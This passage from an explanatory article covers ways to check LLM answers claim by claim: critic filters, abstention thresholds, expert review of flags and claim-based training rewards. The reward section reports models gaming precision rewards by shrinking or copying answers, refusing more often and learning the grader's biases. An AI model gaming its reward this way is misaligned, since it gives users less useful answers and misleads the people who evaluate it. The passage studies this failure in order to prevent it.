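The grader should then check the whole revised answer, because an edit can damage a sentence the grader had not flagged. If the revision has lost supported claims, the system can go back to the earlier version.

### Filtering out rejected claims

A simpler system deletes whatever the grader rejects, without rewriting anything. In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026), Assi, Karabadji and colleagues had models list relations between genes, diseases and chemicals in 75 research abstracts. They then used a second "critic" prompt to check whether the text explicitly supported each relation, and kept only those the critic marked correct.

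With Llama 3.2, the critic cut the number of wrong relations from 1,089 to 452. Recall fell from 9.0% to 6.2%, and precision rose only from 5.0% to 7.9%. The number of correct relations, which can be calculated from the published precision, shows the cost more directly:

| Model and extraction prompt | Wrong relations, before and after the critic | Correct relations, before and after the critic |
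|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, no example | 1,089 → 452 | about 57 → 39 |
| Llama 3.2, one example | 395 → 234 | about 59 → 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95 → 7 | about 47 → 20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, extended thinking | 31 → 11 | about 39 → 22 |

Without extended thinking, Claude's precision rose from 33.1% to 74.1%, but the critic also deleted more than half of the correct relations. The paper's tables give different precision figures for Llama, so its exact counts are less certain.

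With Llama and no example, about 97% of the critic's rejections were right, but random rejections would have been right about 95% of the time because 95% of the relations were wrong. The critic was still somewhat better than random, since it removed 58.5% of the wrong relations and about a third of the correct ones.

Adding one example to Llama's extraction prompt removed more wrong relations than adding the critic did, and lost no correct ones overall. Many of the original errors were relations described in words that didn't match the dataset's fixed categories. A critic that checks whether the text supports a relation can't be expected to catch those errors. When a filter rejects a large share of a model's output, the original prompt is worth improving first.

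### Withholding an answer when the grader is unsure

A system can also withhold the whole answer if any claim fails, but false alarms then add up quickly. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another. The system would then withhold 64% of answers whose 20 claims are all supported (1 − 0.95²⁰). Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would withhold 18%. It is safer to withhold an answer only when an essential claim fails or the grader can't reach a reliable verdict.

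Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, give a rule for the second case. The grader judges whether a short answer is correct in up to three steps:

1. It judges from memory. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, and the grader judges again with the top three results. If its uncertainty is below a second threshold, the system accepts this verdict.
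3. Otherwise, the grader abstains, and the item is left for a person.

The system measures uncertainty from the probabilities the model gives to its possible verdicts. To set the thresholds, it runs both kinds of judgement on items with known labels. It then chooses the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts while keeping an upper estimate of the error rate below a chosen limit.

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10%, with 95% confidence. If a pair of thresholds accepts 200 of the labelled items, the grader may be wrong on at most 12 of them. Twelve errors is a rate of 6%, but because the sample is small, the 95% upper bound is about 9.5%. With 13 errors, the bound would be above 10%.

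The guarantee covers the average error rate among accepted verdicts, not any particular verdict. Because it counts misses and false alarms together, a grader that approves everything can still look good, as it can under raw agreement. Anyone worried mainly about misses needs a separate limit on them.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- **The new items resemble the labelled ones.** Both must be independent draws from the same kind of material. A set of trivia questions can't set the thresholds for medical advice.
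- **The labels are right.** In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model produced them by comparing answers with references, so the guarantee concerns agreement with that model.
- **The thresholds are fixed in advance.** The method picks the best of many pairs using the same labelled data, which weakens the formal guarantee. A stricter version corrects for this.
- **Search results stay similar.** When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches after about three months, many of the pages had changed. The error rate still stayed below the limit on both datasets they checked.

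In the experiments, the average error rate never exceeded the limit, but a strict limit left few accepted verdicts. The table shows the share that the system accepted when Qwen3 8B graded its own answers:

| Questions | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 63% | 100% |
| PopQA | 0% | 87% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 2% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 4% | 74% |

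The search step accounts for much of this. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the system could accept 82% of verdicts at the 20% limit with search, but only 7% without it. But search results made the grader less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, so the system also needs the second threshold.

When a claim already has an evidence bundle, the first step could use that bundle instead of the grader's memory, and the second step could search for more passages. Badshah and colleagues didn't test this version, and nobody reviewed the items on which the grader abstained.

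### Sending flagged items to people

Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, followed up on a model's flags. They checked 1,431 entries in CIViC, a public database where volunteers record published findings about cancer mutations. For each entry, the system retrieved passages from the cited paper, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task labelled the entry three times. The system flagged the entry if any of the three labels disagreed with it.

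It flagged 278 entries, of which an expert could assess 245. Only 91 of these (37.1%) needed action or had already been rejected or marked for revision. Sixteen contained ordinary human errors, such as the wrong disease or a drug the paper had not tested. Many of the others were too general or too specific, or predated a change in the database's format.

Nearly two thirds of the flags were therefore false alarms. Automatically deleting flagged entries would have removed many correct ones, but the flags were useful as a list for experts to review. In a random sample of 90 entries, four of the 14 flagged ones contained errors (28.6%), compared with three of the 76 unflagged ones (3.9%). Reviewing only the flagged 15.6% would have caught four of the seven errors, or 57%. With so few errors, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

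At the rate found in the sample, the 1,153 unflagged entries in the full set would contain about 45 errors. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time checking a random selection of unflagged entries. This catches a few of the missed errors and shows whether they are becoming more common.

### Using the labels as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This reward can be computed from the claim labels. The model then learns to avoid any kind of correct statement that the grader consistently marks as wrong, and to repeat any kind of error that the grader consistently misses.

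If the reward is precision, a model can raise it by making only its safest claim, because precision ignores omissions. The earlier answer about Marie Curie contained three of the four required facts and had a precision of 0.60. An answer stating only that she was born in Warsaw would have a precision of 1.00, despite three false negatives.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5 9B for the share of its sentences that retrieved passages supported. On ASQA, that share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of text copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the score for including the expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

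A penalty for drifting too far from the original model limited copying, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. With a direct penalty for copying, the model refused 64.5% of the questions.

Pham and colleagues instead reward individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and it says more than the question already implies. Training compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so an empty sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. But the method has no list of required facts, so a model can still leave one out.

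Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, add terms for detail and relevance. With F supported claims out of T, their reward is

```
F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)
```

A language model decides whether the answer is better, and λ and μ weight the two added terms. The table shows averages over six question sets for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how often another grader preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

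| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Precision alone didn't reduce the number of supported claims here, perhaps partly because the "+ 1" in the formula gives one correct claim a score of 1/2 and ten a score of 10/11. But the answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said little about him and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

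Rewarding recall alone has the opposite fault. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a grader rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. Rewarding F1 instead worked for longer, but the grader eventually began repeating the same critique. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a weighted F1 to combine coverage of the required content with the share of the answer that is both correct and necessary. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both true claims and coverage of a checklist. The checklist comes from verified facts that the original model could already express, so training doesn't push the model to state things it never learned.

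In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the labels to prepare better training answers. If a claim fails, the system asks the model whether the claim is factual, without showing it any sources. If the model replies "unknown", the system deletes the claim; otherwise, the model corrects it. Training on the best answers raised the share of factual claims in Llama 3 8B's biographies from 51.0% to 65.4%. The trained model wrote less about obscure people and more about well-known ones.

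In an independent test, however, Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods, including the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and found no substantial improvement over the original model. They used less training than the original studies, and only a tenth as much for the Chen and Kulikov method, so the methods may work better at full scale. Of the five, FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, but the model trained with it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 12.0 before training.

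Switching the source of evidence from web search to Wikipedia changed the scores more than any training method did. A trained model may also have learned the tendencies of the grader used to reward it, so its final evaluation should use a different grader and include some answers labelled by people.
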